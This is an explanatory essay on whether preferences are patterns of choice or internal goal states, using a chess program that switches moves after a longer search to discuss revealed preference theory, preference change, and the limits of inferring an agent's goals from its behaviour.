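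Beck objects to the condition about features that affect choice. Move A has many features, such as capturing a knight, ending on a light square and offering a certain chance of winning. The description should include the chance of winning and leave out the colour of the square, because only the chance of winning affects what the program plays. Beck argues that this is because the program's preferences depend on one feature and not the other. Choosing the right features therefore requires the information about motives that Thoma hoped to do without. A behaviourist could answer that an observer can vary the features one at a time and see which ones change the move, without knowing why they do. Preferences could then still be patterns of choice, although the observer would have learned a lot about what motivates the agent.

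Hausman replies to Thoma with an example from Guala. Two people go to the same pizzeria. One likes it best, while the other prefers a rival that he wrongly believes is closed. On Thoma's proposal, the mistaken diner chose from a set that did not include the rival, so the two diners made different choices, although nobody watching them could tell. Hausman adds that finding out what they believe would require assumptions about what they want, but he grants that economists may not need to explain how they infer people's beliefs.

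Hausman also objects to defining preferences by choices that nobody has made. Thoma counts what an agent would choose as well as what it does choose. Hausman sees a hypothetical choice as a prediction, based on how the agent is disposed to choose if it believes it has certain options. He thinks such a disposition is already a mental preference.

A related difficulty is that people often care about outcomes they cannot choose. Hausman's example is voting, where people choose how to mark a ballot but not who wins. Similarly, a chess program can choose to win only when it has a legal move that gives checkmate. If preferences rank only the available options, the program has no preference for winning over losing in most positions. Describing each move by its chances of a win, draw or loss takes the outcomes into account, but that description again depends on the program's estimates.

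### The argument from causality

Economists often explain a choice by a preference. If the preference is the choice, this explains nothing, because nothing can cause itself. "The program played A because it preferred A" would mean only that it played A because it played A. Ken Binmore, an economist who defends revealed preference theory, accepts this. Vredenburgh (2023) reports in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* that, for Binmore, we say someone prefers b to a because they choose b, not that they choose b because they prefer it.

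In *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2019), Vredenburgh defends the theory by rejecting the view of explanation behind the objection. She adopts a unificationist view instead, on which, roughly, a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns. In a later paper, she argues that behavioural preferences can be causes after all. She treats a preference as a disposition to choose, and takes her main example from Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation.

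In the model, agents from two groups live on a grid. Each agent stays where it is if a large enough share of its neighbours belongs to its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty place where this is true. When the groups are about equal in size and everyone has the same threshold, a threshold above one third produces segregation and a lower one does not. Vredenburgh considers the threshold, which is a rule of behaviour, a cause because changing it changes the pattern. The neighbourhood ends up segregated whether the agents follow the rule out of prejudice or from a mild wish for some familiar neighbours.

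She concedes that this works better for patterns across many agents than for a single agent's choice, which the agent's reasons often explain better. She also argues that behavioural preferences explain an agent's actions well when its surroundings largely determine them. Herbert Simon's example was an ant crossing a beach, whose winding path reflects the shape of the sand more than any complexity in the ant. A chess player with only one legal move is similarly constrained. But the board can't explain the switch from A to B, because it was identical both times. The longer search caused the switch, and explaining how requires looking at what the program calculated.

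Beck answers a related defence, which he finds in Vredenburgh's earlier paper and other work. On a common view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. A behaviourist might say that choosing coffee over tea causes someone to choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. To test this, we would have to change the first choice without changing what produced it. If someone pushed the drinker's hand towards the tea, the drinker would presumably still choose the toss for coffee. Likewise, if an outsider forced the chess program to play B after a short search, its estimates would still favour A, and it would play A the next time. The drinker's two choices share an underlying cause, which Beck thinks is what economists mean by a preference.

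This is less damaging to the argument from Schelling's model, where what changes is a standing disposition. But Beck asks how the view differs from functionalism if changing a disposition also changes the mechanism behind it. Functionalism holds that a preference is an internal state identified by its causal role. Vredenburgh replies that functionalism attributes mental states to things that do not seem to have any, and that in some models the disposition does not belong to the agent alone.

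Behaviourists can also explain choices by their context, so that a change in circumstances causes a change in choice. Beck tests this with another of Guala's examples, in which two neighbours give nothing towards a Christmas fair. One hates Christmas fairs. The other would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to give, and regrets that it will not take place. His regret is evidence that he would contribute if others did. This makes sense if regret is evidence of his motives, but a behaviourist has no obvious way to explain why it is relevant. The chess program's search log is similar evidence. If it shows that the program rated move A highly only because it wins a knight, an observer can guess that a longer search might lower that rating.

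### An agent with a table and no goal

The behaviourist account looks strongest for agents that have no internal representation of a goal. martinkunev describes a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, which lists one move for each position. The program always moves first, and the table makes it open in the top right square. An observer can say from this pattern of choice that it prefers the top right to every other opening move, even though it makes no estimates and contains nothing that represents winning.

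The program's choices don't rank every pair of squares. It never opens in the top centre or the middle, because the top right is always available. Under the definition used above, it would prefer each of these squares to the other, since it never chooses either when the other is available. The definition must therefore also require that an agent that prefers x to y sometimes chooses x when y is available. With that added, the program has no preference between the two squares.

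The table can also leave out positions that never arise after an opening in the top right, and the program would crash if someone set one up. martinkunev concludes that an agent can work well without having a preference between every pair of alternatives. Someone who said that the program wanted to win could rank the missing positions by how good they are for it, but nothing in the table would support those rankings.

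Even Hausman grants that a behavioural account applies more widely than his own mental account, which he says covers only human preferences. He accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs. The lookup table is even less like a human, because it is hard to find any beliefs in it.

The drawback of this generality is that an observer who records only moves has to add assumptions to predict play in new positions. In martinkunev's example, an observer who assumes that the placement of the pieces does not matter concludes from one capture that the program prefers taking bishops to taking pawns. Some of the predictions that follow from this conclusion will be wrong, though it covers many positions.

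More time does not make the tic-tac-toe program play better, because it only looks up each move in a table. A programmer can improve it by replacing an entry that leads to a loss with one that leads to a draw. A behaviourist can say that the program's preference in that position has changed. Anyone who says that the program got better at pursuing the same preference has to find that preference outside the table, perhaps in the programmer who wanted it to stop losing.

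## Preference as a goal that directs choice

The tic-tac-toe program plays from a table that contains nothing about winning, but the code of the chess program in the running example contains a score for a win, which the program uses whenever it picks a move. On the goal-based account, a preference is an internal state that directs choice, as this score does. Philosophers of economics call the view mentalism because they mostly discuss people, whose internal states are mental. For a mentalist, whether the program's preference changed between the short search and the long one depends on what happened to that state.

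### Preferences as causes

In an example from Dietrich and List, Franz leaves his office and buys a cappuccino at Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office does not. Neither the preference nor the belief alone would have led him to go. If a colleague had just made coffee and told him so, he would probably have stayed in the office, even though his preference was the same.

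For a functionalist, beliefs are the states that represent the world for the agent, and preferences are the states that motivate its actions, whether those states consist of neurons or software. Dietrich and List rely on the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of a mental state, even if having one involves something more, such as conscious feeling.

In the chess program, the score of 1 for a win plays the motivating role, and the estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 play the representing role. This is why a programmer can rewrite the search without changing the preference. Adding alpha-beta pruning changes the code, but if the new code still uses its estimates to steer towards wins, something in it plays the same role as before.

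Dietrich and List base their comparison of preferences with electrons on how physicists decide what exists. The standard theory of particle physics could not be true without the Higgs boson, so physicists had reason to believe in it before anyone detected one. The best theories of economic choice describe agents with preferences and beliefs, so economists who accept those theories should provisionally believe that these states exist. The argument is only as strong as the theories, and if people turned out to take the first option that is good enough, economists would have to believe in whatever states a theory of that behaviour required. The argument is hardly needed for a chess program, since anyone with the code can look for such states directly.

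A mentalist can also hold that two agents who make the same choices have different preferences. The polite guest who leaves the largest piece of cake may be following a rule of manners, or may want the host's approval. Dietrich and List think one of these explanations can be correct even if both predict the same choices.

### Rankings that take everything into account

Daniel Hausman, also a mentalist, calls a preference a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of alternatives by everything the agent considers relevant to the choice. If Jill cares about her uncle as well as herself, a ranking by her own enjoyment alone is partial, and an observer cannot tell from it what she will choose.

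Hausman allows that a total ranking can rest on a whim or on ignorance, and that the agent may abandon it after thinking again. The short search produced a ranking like this. It put A above B based on everything the program had found so far, and further search overturned it. If we extend Hausman's account from people to the program, the program really did prefer A and then stopped preferring it.

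This happens because Hausman's rankings cover actions as well as their consequences. An agent ranks actions partly by what it believes they will lead to, so its ranking can change when those beliefs do. But when Dietrich and List explain Franz's trip, they cite his preference for coffee, which he would still have if he learned that Starbucks had closed. Two mentalists could therefore agree about every internal state of the chess program and disagree about whether "its preference" changed, because one means its ranking of moves and the other means its ranking of results.

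### Fundamental and derived preferences

Philosophers who study preference change deal with this by distinguishing derived preferences from fundamental ones. An agent holds a derived preference because of a more fundamental preference and beliefs about how to serve it. A fundamental preference does not rest on any other preference in this way.

Someone offers a friend a choice between two lottery tickets. The friend doesn't care which she gets until she learns that one of them has won this week's draw, and then she strongly prefers that one. Her preference for that ticket is new, but it follows from what she has just learned and her existing preference for a winning ticket.

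There are two tests for whether a preference is derived. The first concerns grounding, or what makes it true that the agent has the preference. The friend prefers the left ticket because she wants a winning ticket and believes that the left one has won. The second concerns justification. If we keep asking her why she prefers something, she will cite one preference after another until she says that she just does, and that last preference is probably fundamental.

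The two tests should agree in a well-functioning mind, but they can give different results. Someone's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees might sustain their preference for studying mathematics over sociology, even though they believe nothing that connects the two. The musical preference would then ground the academic one without justifying it.

The same preference can also be fundamental in one agent and derived in another. One club player tries to win because he wants the prize money. Another would try just as hard without a prize. Both prefer winning to losing, but the preference is fundamental only in the second player.

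The chess program's preference for A depended on the score for a win and the estimates. If a programmer had swapped the scores, so that a win counted 0 and any other result 1, A would have been worth 0.3 and B 0.4, and the program would have played B on the same estimates. The preference for winning depends on neither the estimates nor any other score in the program. The longer search therefore removed a derived preference, for A over B, but did not change the fundamental preference for winning.

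A derived preference is still a preference, so even on the goal-based account, one of the program's preferences changed. On this account, reduced uncertainty caused the change, though the reader on LessWrong had presented reduced uncertainty and a changed preference as alternatives.

New information can also change a fundamental preference directly, rather than a derived one. Suppose an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of someone they loved, and afterwards no longer cares for parties. They have not learned from the letter that parties are a poor way to get something else they want. To classify a change, an observer has to trace how the information had its effect. This is easy for the chess program, because the observer can see in the search log that the estimate for A fell and that this reversed the ranking of moves.

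### Two ways to set out a decision

Decision theorists do not all draw this distinction in their mathematics. The framework that Savage published in 1954 does. It divides a decision into acts, states of the world and consequences. A student who is wondering whether to apply to a university might value the possible consequences like this:

| | The university would accept her | The university would reject her |
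|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 (a place, for some effort) | −10 (wasted effort) |
| Do not apply | 0 | 0 |

If she thinks her chance of being accepted by the university is 0.4, the expected utility of applying is (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × −10) = 2, so she applies. If she then learns that more people are competing for places and lowers the chance to 0.3, the expected utility falls to (0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × −10) = −1, so she does not apply. If she instead keeps the chance at 0.4 but loses interest in the course, so that a place is worth only 10 to her, the expected utility is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2, and again she does not apply.

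Her decision is the same in both cases, but in Savage's framework the first change is in her probabilities and the second is in her utilities. The framework has one function for the utility of consequences and another for the expected utility of acts, and her preferences over acts derive from the first function and her beliefs. The chess program's longer search likewise changed its probabilities and not its utilities.

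The framework has drawbacks. It gives the student no preferences over states, so it cannot express her hope that the university is inclined to accept her. It also requires a consequence to have the same value whichever act led to it. A chess player who enjoys winning by a sacrifice more than winning by patient defence violates this requirement, unless we describe the two wins as different consequences.

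Richard Jeffrey removed these restrictions in 1965 by assigning values to propositions. "The program plays A" and "the program wins" are both propositions, so a single desirability function covers both. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. This lets the student prefer that the university be inclined to accept her, but the function doesn't distinguish goals from means.

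Desirability is often read as the value of learning that a proposition is true, so a proposition that is already certain has a desirability of zero. On this reading, the value of winning depends on the program's beliefs. After the short search, the program is sure to play A and expects to win with probability 0.7, so news of a win is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. After the long search, it is sure to play B and expects to win with probability 0.6, so news of a win is worth 0.4. The value of news of any other result rises from −0.7 to −0.6. The difference between the two values is 1 in both cases, so the ranking of results does not change. But Jeffrey's framework does not itself distinguish fundamental from derived preferences, so a mentalist who uses it has to show separately which preferences depend on which.

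### Tastes that never change

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took the idea of a constant goal much further by proposing that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, do not change from year to year and are the same for everyone. In their view, an economist who explains behaviour by a change in taste has given up too early and should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They said nobody could prove their proposal directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains.

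The proposal depends on a distinction between goods and what people use them for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. Stigler and Becker therefore treat each household as a small producer. It combines goods, time and skill to make what they call commodities, and its utility depends only on those commodities. A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is what the household must give up to make a little more of it.

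One of their examples is good music, which people tend to like more as they hear more of it. A listener produces the commodity, music appreciation, from time and "music capital", the skill that comes from earlier listening. With more skill, an hour yields more appreciation, so its shadow price falls and the listener consumes more of it, even though the utility function hasn't changed.

With heroin, by contrast, past use makes the commodity, euphoria, more expensive to produce. Suppose a dose gives a new user one unit of euphoria but a regular user only half a unit. Someone who cuts back from ten units of euphoria to eight as they become a regular user goes from ten doses to sixteen. If they cut back to four units, they need only eight doses. Heroin use therefore grows only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that people reduce it little when its price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude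 that inelastic demand causes the addiction, whereas the usual explanation is that addiction makes demand inelastic.

They treat fashion similarly. If someone wants social distinction, and clothes provide it only while they are new in the right way, that person can love jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s and dislike them now without having changed taste. The jackets no longer provide the distinction the person still wants.

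Practice makes the music listener better at producing appreciation, just as a longer search makes the chess program better at winning. An observer who saw only the behaviour might think that either had acquired a new taste. But unlike the program's wins, appreciation and euphoria cannot be measured apart from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Stigler and Becker's theory still makes some testable predictions, such as that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, and the use of beneficially addictive goods much more.

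### Three models of a changing preference

Economists have sometimes had little choice but to assume stable tastes, because they lacked a precise theory of how tastes change. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examined whether stable tastes are enough to explain behaviour in general. He compared three models, which differ in what they allow to vary:

| Model | Information | Prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
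|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Can change | Fixed | Fixed |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Generalised conditioning | Can change | Can change | Can change |

In classical conditioning, an agent that becomes certain of something adopts the probabilities it already held conditional on it. Before the lottery draw, the friend could see that the left ticket's number was 12345, so she was nearly certain that the ticket would win if that number came up. When she hears that 12345 came up, she becomes nearly certain that the ticket has won.

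Jeffrey conditioning also covers changes that stop short of certainty. Suppose the chess program never wins after A if the attack on the king works, and wins 80 per cent of the time if the attack fails. After the short search, the program gives the attack a 1/8 chance of working, so its estimate for A is (1/8 × 0) + (7/8 × 0.8) = 0.7. The long search raises that chance to 7/8, which lowers the estimate to (7/8 × 0) + (1/8 × 0.8) = 0.1. The program is still uncertain whether the attack works, and the chances of winning in each case have not changed. Classical conditioning would require certainty that the attack works, and the estimate would then fall to 0.

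In both models, therefore, the preference for winning stays fixed and beliefs explain the switch to B. But neither model explains how calculation alone could change the probability from 1/8 to 7/8, so both need a theory of logical uncertainty.

Of the three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, only the last, generalised conditioning, covers the program that someone edited to count a draw as 0.5. In this model, the new value of a move is the average of the new values of its possible results, weighted by their new probabilities. The edit changed the value of a draw but none of the probabilities. The models therefore put the edit and the longer search in different classes, which the behaviourist could do only by taking the program's beliefs into account.

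Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's Bayesian approach is unrealistic and ignores information about how similar different rankings are. He compares it with a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which an agent that changes one preference revises as few of its others as consistency allows. Bradley's approach does not require the agent to adopt the most similar ranking available, which matters to anyone who wants to say that the rest of an agent's preferences stayed the same.

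In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) questions whether preferences come mechanically from intrinsic desires plus information. He treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind. The chess program computes its ranking of moves from a stored score and a set of estimates, but a person choosing between two careers may have no stored utilities, and may settle what they prefer only by deciding. The division into fundamental and derived preferences therefore fits the program better than it fits that person.

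### A goal deep enough to survive anything

A theorist who wants to avoid admitting a change of preference can describe the alternatives in more detail, so that they include whatever seems to have made the difference. The theorist can then say that the agent always had the same preferences over these detailed alternatives and only learned something new about them. Stigler and Becker did this when they replaced preferences over jackets with preferences over social distinction.

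The recipe also works in cases where it shouldn't. The person who tired of a brand of mustard could have wanted novelty all along, and discovered that the old brand no longer provided it. The edited chess program could have aimed to please its programmer all along, and learned from the edit that the programmer values draws. If such descriptions are always acceptable, we never have to say, on the goal-based account, that a fundamental preference has changed. The account then has the same problem as that of the behaviourist who treats every difference as part of the circumstances.

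Dietrich and List have also studied choices that depend on which reasons motivate an agent, where it is harder to say whether the agent's underlying preferences have changed. Suppose someone wants to be an influencer because they dream of fame. A week later, fame no longer motivates them, although they have learned nothing new about it, and they would rather be a teacher. Their preference between the careers changed, and information does not explain the change. But we could still say that this preference, too, was derived from a constant underlying ranking, which put influencing first whenever fame motivated them and teaching first whenever it did not.

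A mentalist can resist the recipe, because on this account a preference is a real state and a claim about it can be false. The preference for winning is a good candidate for such a state. It was in the chess program before the switch, a programmer can find and change it, and it helps to predict moves in positions that nobody has yet tried. Nothing in the code supports attributing to the program a goal of pleasing the programmer. The program never estimates what the programmer would like, and it would have responded in the same way if someone had changed the score for a draw by accident.

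The same standard counts against a fixed taste for euphoria. Heroin interferes with the brain, so if preferences are brain states, we should expect it to change some of them directly. Growing up may also change some directly. Bradley adds that the beliefs a theorist must invent to keep tastes constant can be as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. Stigler and Becker could still fairly criticise theorists who assume a change of taste too soon, since someone who explained the jackets that way might never have thought of social distinction.

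### Does any preference stand on its own?

The distinction between fundamental and derived preferences assumes that some preferences do not rest on others. Bradley questioned a similar assumption in 2017, in reply to Ken Binmore, who had called a preference intrinsic if nothing we could learn would change it. Bradley answered that people want wealth, beauty and health in most circumstances, but not if having them would make others envious enough to kill. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

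This seems right as an objection to Binmore's definition, but information can change a fundamental preference. The outgoing person's liking for parties was fundamental until a letter ended it. Bradley's examples are a greater threat if they mean that every preference an agent has already rests on another. The chain of support would then have to be either endless, which is impossible in a finite mind, or circular. In a circular chain, someone would prefer philosophy to finance because they value thought above money, and value thought above money because they prefer philosophy to finance, which justifies neither. Many preferences also seem to rest on no other preference. A person can prefer the smell of old books to an expensive perfume and have no further reason to give.

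The argument about circles is weaker than it looks, since a person's values might support one another without any of them coming first. But the goal-based conclusion about the chess player does not depend on this argument. Even if no preference is more basic than the rest, we can ask whether a particular change began with a belief or with a desire. The program switched to B because its estimate for A changed, while the edited program switched because the value it gave to a draw changed.

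Bradley's worry hardly applies to the program, because it scores a win as 1 whatever it believes and has no beliefs about what winning leads to. By contrast, a person playing for prize money may stop wanting to win after hearing that the sponsor has gone bankrupt.

### A goal written in the code

martinkunev raises a different problem in the original LessWrong post. A programmer can write a preference into a program, but it may misdescribe how the program acts. Imagine a settings file that lists a draw as worth 0.5, and a search routine that never reads the file and goes on treating draws as losses. If A wins slightly more often but B otherwise draws, the program should play B according to the file. It plays A.

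This refutes the view that labels in the code identify a program's preferences. For a functionalist, the number in the file is not a preference, because it plays no part in producing moves. The number that the search routine uses does play that part, whatever its label. But the functionalist must accept that the code alone may not reveal which state is the preference. Finding out how each state affects the program's choices requires studying its behaviour, including what it would do if the state were different.

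The question is harder to settle when the written goal has only a small effect. In most positions, the program compares numbers from the evaluation function rather than the score for a win. If that function overvalues extra pieces, the program will repeatedly pursue them, much as it took the knight after the short search. An observer could reasonably suspect that it prefers pieces to wins.

One way to check is to give the program a position where its search finds both a checkmate that requires giving up its queen and a move that keeps the queen. If it gives up the queen to force mate two moves later, the score for a win outweighs the count of pieces whenever the two conflict within its search, which suggests that it values pieces as a means of winning. If it keeps the queen and passes up the mate, the score of 1 that its code assigns to a win is a poor guide to what it prefers.

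## Can behaviour separate the goal from the competence?

The chess program's code shows how it scores a win, but an observer who sees only the moves has to infer both the program's goal and how well it pursues that goal. A mistake about one produces a mistake about the other. Anyone who overrates the program's skill will take its capture of the knight as a sign that its goal ranks knights above wins.

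AI researchers use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But they also note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a basic problem that economists and AI researchers still share. This problem arises even if the agent always chooses well, and it gets worse if the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is.

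### Three explanations of the same moves

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of an agent's behaviour into two parts. The reward function is the numerical goal that the agent pursues. The planner is the procedure that turns this goal into behaviour, including all its errors and limits. Together they produce a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation:

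planner(reward function) = policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the agent will do. The observer still has to find the planner and the reward function behind the policy.

In the running example, the program's policy is to play A after a short search and B after a long one. A competent planner would do this if its reward function gave 1 for a win and 0 for any other result. It would play the move with the highest expected reward that its search could find.

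A planner with both its goal and its choice of moves reversed would play the same moves as one that tries to win. Its reward function gives −1 for a win and 0 for any other result, so its goal is to avoid winning. But after running the same search, it plays the move with the lowest expected reward, which is the worst move for its goal and the one most likely to win.

A greedy planner takes whichever move brings the highest immediate reward. It would also match the program's moves if its reward function gave 1 for the move the program actually plays and 0 for every other move.

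| Planner | Rewards after short search | Rewards after long search | Rule | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | A 0.7, B 0.6 | A 0.1, B 0.6 | Highest | A, then B |
| Reversed | A −0.7, B −0.6 | A −0.1, B −0.6 | Lowest | A, then B |
| Greedy | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | Highest | A, then B |

The goal stayed the same with either planner, but the extra search made the program better at pursuing it with the competent planner and worse with the reversed one. If the long search's estimates are right, A gave the program with the reversed planner only a 0.1 chance of the win its goal was to avoid, and the extra search led it to a move with a 0.6 chance.

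If we assume the greedy planner, the program never made a mistake and the reward moved from A to B, which matches martinkunev's view that the preference changed. If the observer counts the compute budget as part of the situation, a single reward function can favour A at the short budget and B at the long one. This matches the other behaviourist view, that the preference is constant but depends on the budget. The dispute about the chess player is therefore partly a choice between pairs of planner and reward that fit exactly the same moves.

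Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy, much as the tic-tac-toe program plays from its table regardless of what anyone wants it to achieve. The program's moves alone therefore rule out no goal, whether that is winning, losing or something unrelated to the game.

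Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. An agent may never have faced a choice that would reveal a particular preference, but if it chooses optimally, an observer can learn more by watching it in other environments. More observation doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

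The result matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can set the program's chance of winning to any value w. The helper falls short of the best result by 1 − w if the program wants to win, and by w if it wants to avoid winning. The larger of these shortfalls is always at least 0.5, half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that gives the same bound more generally, for a helper who cannot rule out any reward function.

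### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That preference might seem to rule out an agent that wants to lose but always fails to, since such an agent seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing.

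Applying the planner to the reward function is a short instruction that produces the policy from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The greedy pair also takes only a short instruction to build from the policy, by giving a reward of 1 for the policy's move and 0 for every other move. The greedy pair is therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.

Changing two signs turns the competent pair into the reversed one. The chess example doesn't need even those changes, since "play the move with the lowest expected score, where every result except a win scores 1" is about as short as "play the move with the highest expected score, where a win scores 1". One pair might still be slightly shorter in some programming language, but the other could be shorter in a different language.

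Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider sensible is more complex than the greedy one. They are mainly concerned with humans, whose errors are hard to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe these people sensibly, we have to treat this effect as a bias and give its size, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy pair contains no such information, since it treats everything people do as exactly what they want.

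They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a chess program. The shortest description of everything the program does may well be its own code, which already contains a search and a score for winning. The greedy pair would need that code too, plus an instruction to reward the moves it produces. The competent pair could then be a few lines shorter than the greedy one, but simplicity still would not be a good reason to reject the reversed pair.

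Counting computing time as well as length does not help much either. The greedy planner reruns the whole policy for each legal move to find the one that earns the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner can recognise a reward function of this form and run the policy just once. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but other contrived pairs would meet that requirement.

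Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The observer cannot learn these from the agent's behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. When a strong chess player leaves their queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, spectators call it a blunder and don't consider that the player wanted to lose it.

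Even when an agent is competent, the goal we infer from its behaviour can depend heavily on our assumptions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and only one unlikely hand can beat hers. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

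Armstrong and Mindermann write out an algorithm for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read the algorithm could tell which Alice it described, if its variables meant what their names suggest. In practice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but to interpret that, we would still have to assume she is trying to get what she wants.

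### Watching the program at several budgets

An observer might hope to learn more about a program's goal by watching the program get stronger. Search alone made Braun's engine far stronger. If a program wins more games as its compute budget grows, it seems unreasonable to say it is trying to lose.

But the reversed pair fits at every budget. Write p for the planner at a particular budget, R for the reward function that pays for wins, and −p for the reversed planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so:

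−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel however long the program searches, so an observer who records its moves at a hundred different search budgets will find that both pairs predict all of them perfectly. On the reversed reading, the program wants to lose and gets worse at losing the longer it searches.

The observer can exclude this reading by assuming that more computation serves the agent's goal. Most people would accept this assumption, but it presupposes part of what the observer was trying to find out. The term "stronger optimiser" has the same problem, because it means stronger at some specified goal, and the competent and reversed pairs specify opposite goals.

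The assumption that more search always serves the goal can also be false. The engine that played without its queen won fewer games when it searched more, so an observer who relied on this assumption would have to conclude that the engine was not trying to win. The weaker assumption that more computation usually helps allows for such cases and still counts against the reversed pair.

Neither assumption excludes the greedy pair. On that reading, the program already gets the most reward possible at every budget, so extra computation never makes it worse. An observer could exclude this pair by assuming that rewards depend only on how the game ends, not on the moves played. But this assumption also excludes the behaviourist's reading before the observer has seen any moves.

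Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a similar case to distinguish persuading people from manipulating them. To every situation, they add a switch that affects only what the person does. The person perfectly pursues one reward function when the switch is off, but acts as if they had another when it is on, perhaps because someone has drugged them.

One explanation treats the person as fully rational, with a goal that depends on the switch. Another keeps the original goal but says the person's planning stops serving it when the switch is on. Both predict everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann favour the second because they think, before considering the behaviour, that the person's true goal is unlikely to depend on the switch. A compute budget is like this switch because it changes which move the program chooses without changing the position on the board.

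An observer who already trusts a model of how the program searches can still learn about its goal by watching it play at several search budgets. Suppose the goal is either to win games or to capture pieces, and the attack after move A ends in checkmate without the opponent winning back the knight. After a short search, the program takes the knight under either goal. After a long search, it plays B if its goal is to win, but still takes the knight if its goal is to capture pieces.

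### Inferring a goal and a budget together

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, developed a statistical method along these lines. They assume that the agent runs a particular search algorithm but stops it after a budget that the observer cannot see. If P(b) is the probability that the agent has budget b, and R is its reward function, then its probability of choosing action a in situation s is:

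P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b), summed over all budgets b

The method searches for the reward function and the budget probabilities that together make the observed actions most likely. Suppose a chess program has the short budget 80 per cent of the time and the long budget otherwise. In the position just described, if its goal is to win, it plays A with the short budget and B with the long one, so it plays A 80 per cent of the time. If its goal is to collect pieces, it always plays A. A single B would therefore rule out the goal of collecting pieces, and a long record with about four As for every B would suggest that the program has the short budget about 80 per cent of the time.

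To save computation, Jacob and colleagues use algorithms that can give an answer whenever they stop, such as iterative deepening. A long search passes through all the shorter ones, so a single run gives predictions of what an agent would do at every budget up to the run's length.

They illustrate the idea with an agent that moves through mazes containing coloured stars. When there is only a blue star, the agent goes to it. When there is also an orange star, the agent goes to the orange one. In a third maze, the orange star is no further away than before, but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. If the agent receives a fixed reward for each star and always finds the best route, no pair of rewards can explain all three journeys. A limited search can explain them, and someone who recognised this could help the agent by telling it which way to turn first.

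The Boltzmann rule cannot explain the change because it makes an agent's errors depend only on the values of its options. The two mazes differ only in how hard the best route is to find. The stars have the same values in both mazes, and the best routes are the same length.

To test the method, Jacob and colleagues created five artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. From the agents' routes, their model inferred the value of each exit and each agent's budget, meaning the number of steps it looked ahead. The model correctly predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next actions in new situations, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model found no significant difference between the agents.

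This is strong evidence that the method works when its assumptions are true, because Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same search model they used to interpret it. They attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Even in these favourable conditions, it was easier to infer how far the agents looked ahead than to infer their exact rewards.

They also applied the method to human chess. They trained a neural network on about 6 million moves, then estimated budgets from a separate set of about 75,000 moves by players with known ratings. The network alone predicted 42.06 per cent of players' moves. Adding a search with a fixed budget raised this to 43.64 per cent, and estimating a separate range of budgets for each level of player raised it to 44.17 per cent. The best existing method, which keeps the amount of search fixed and adjusts how strongly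 it relies on the network's initial prediction, reached 43.77 per cent.

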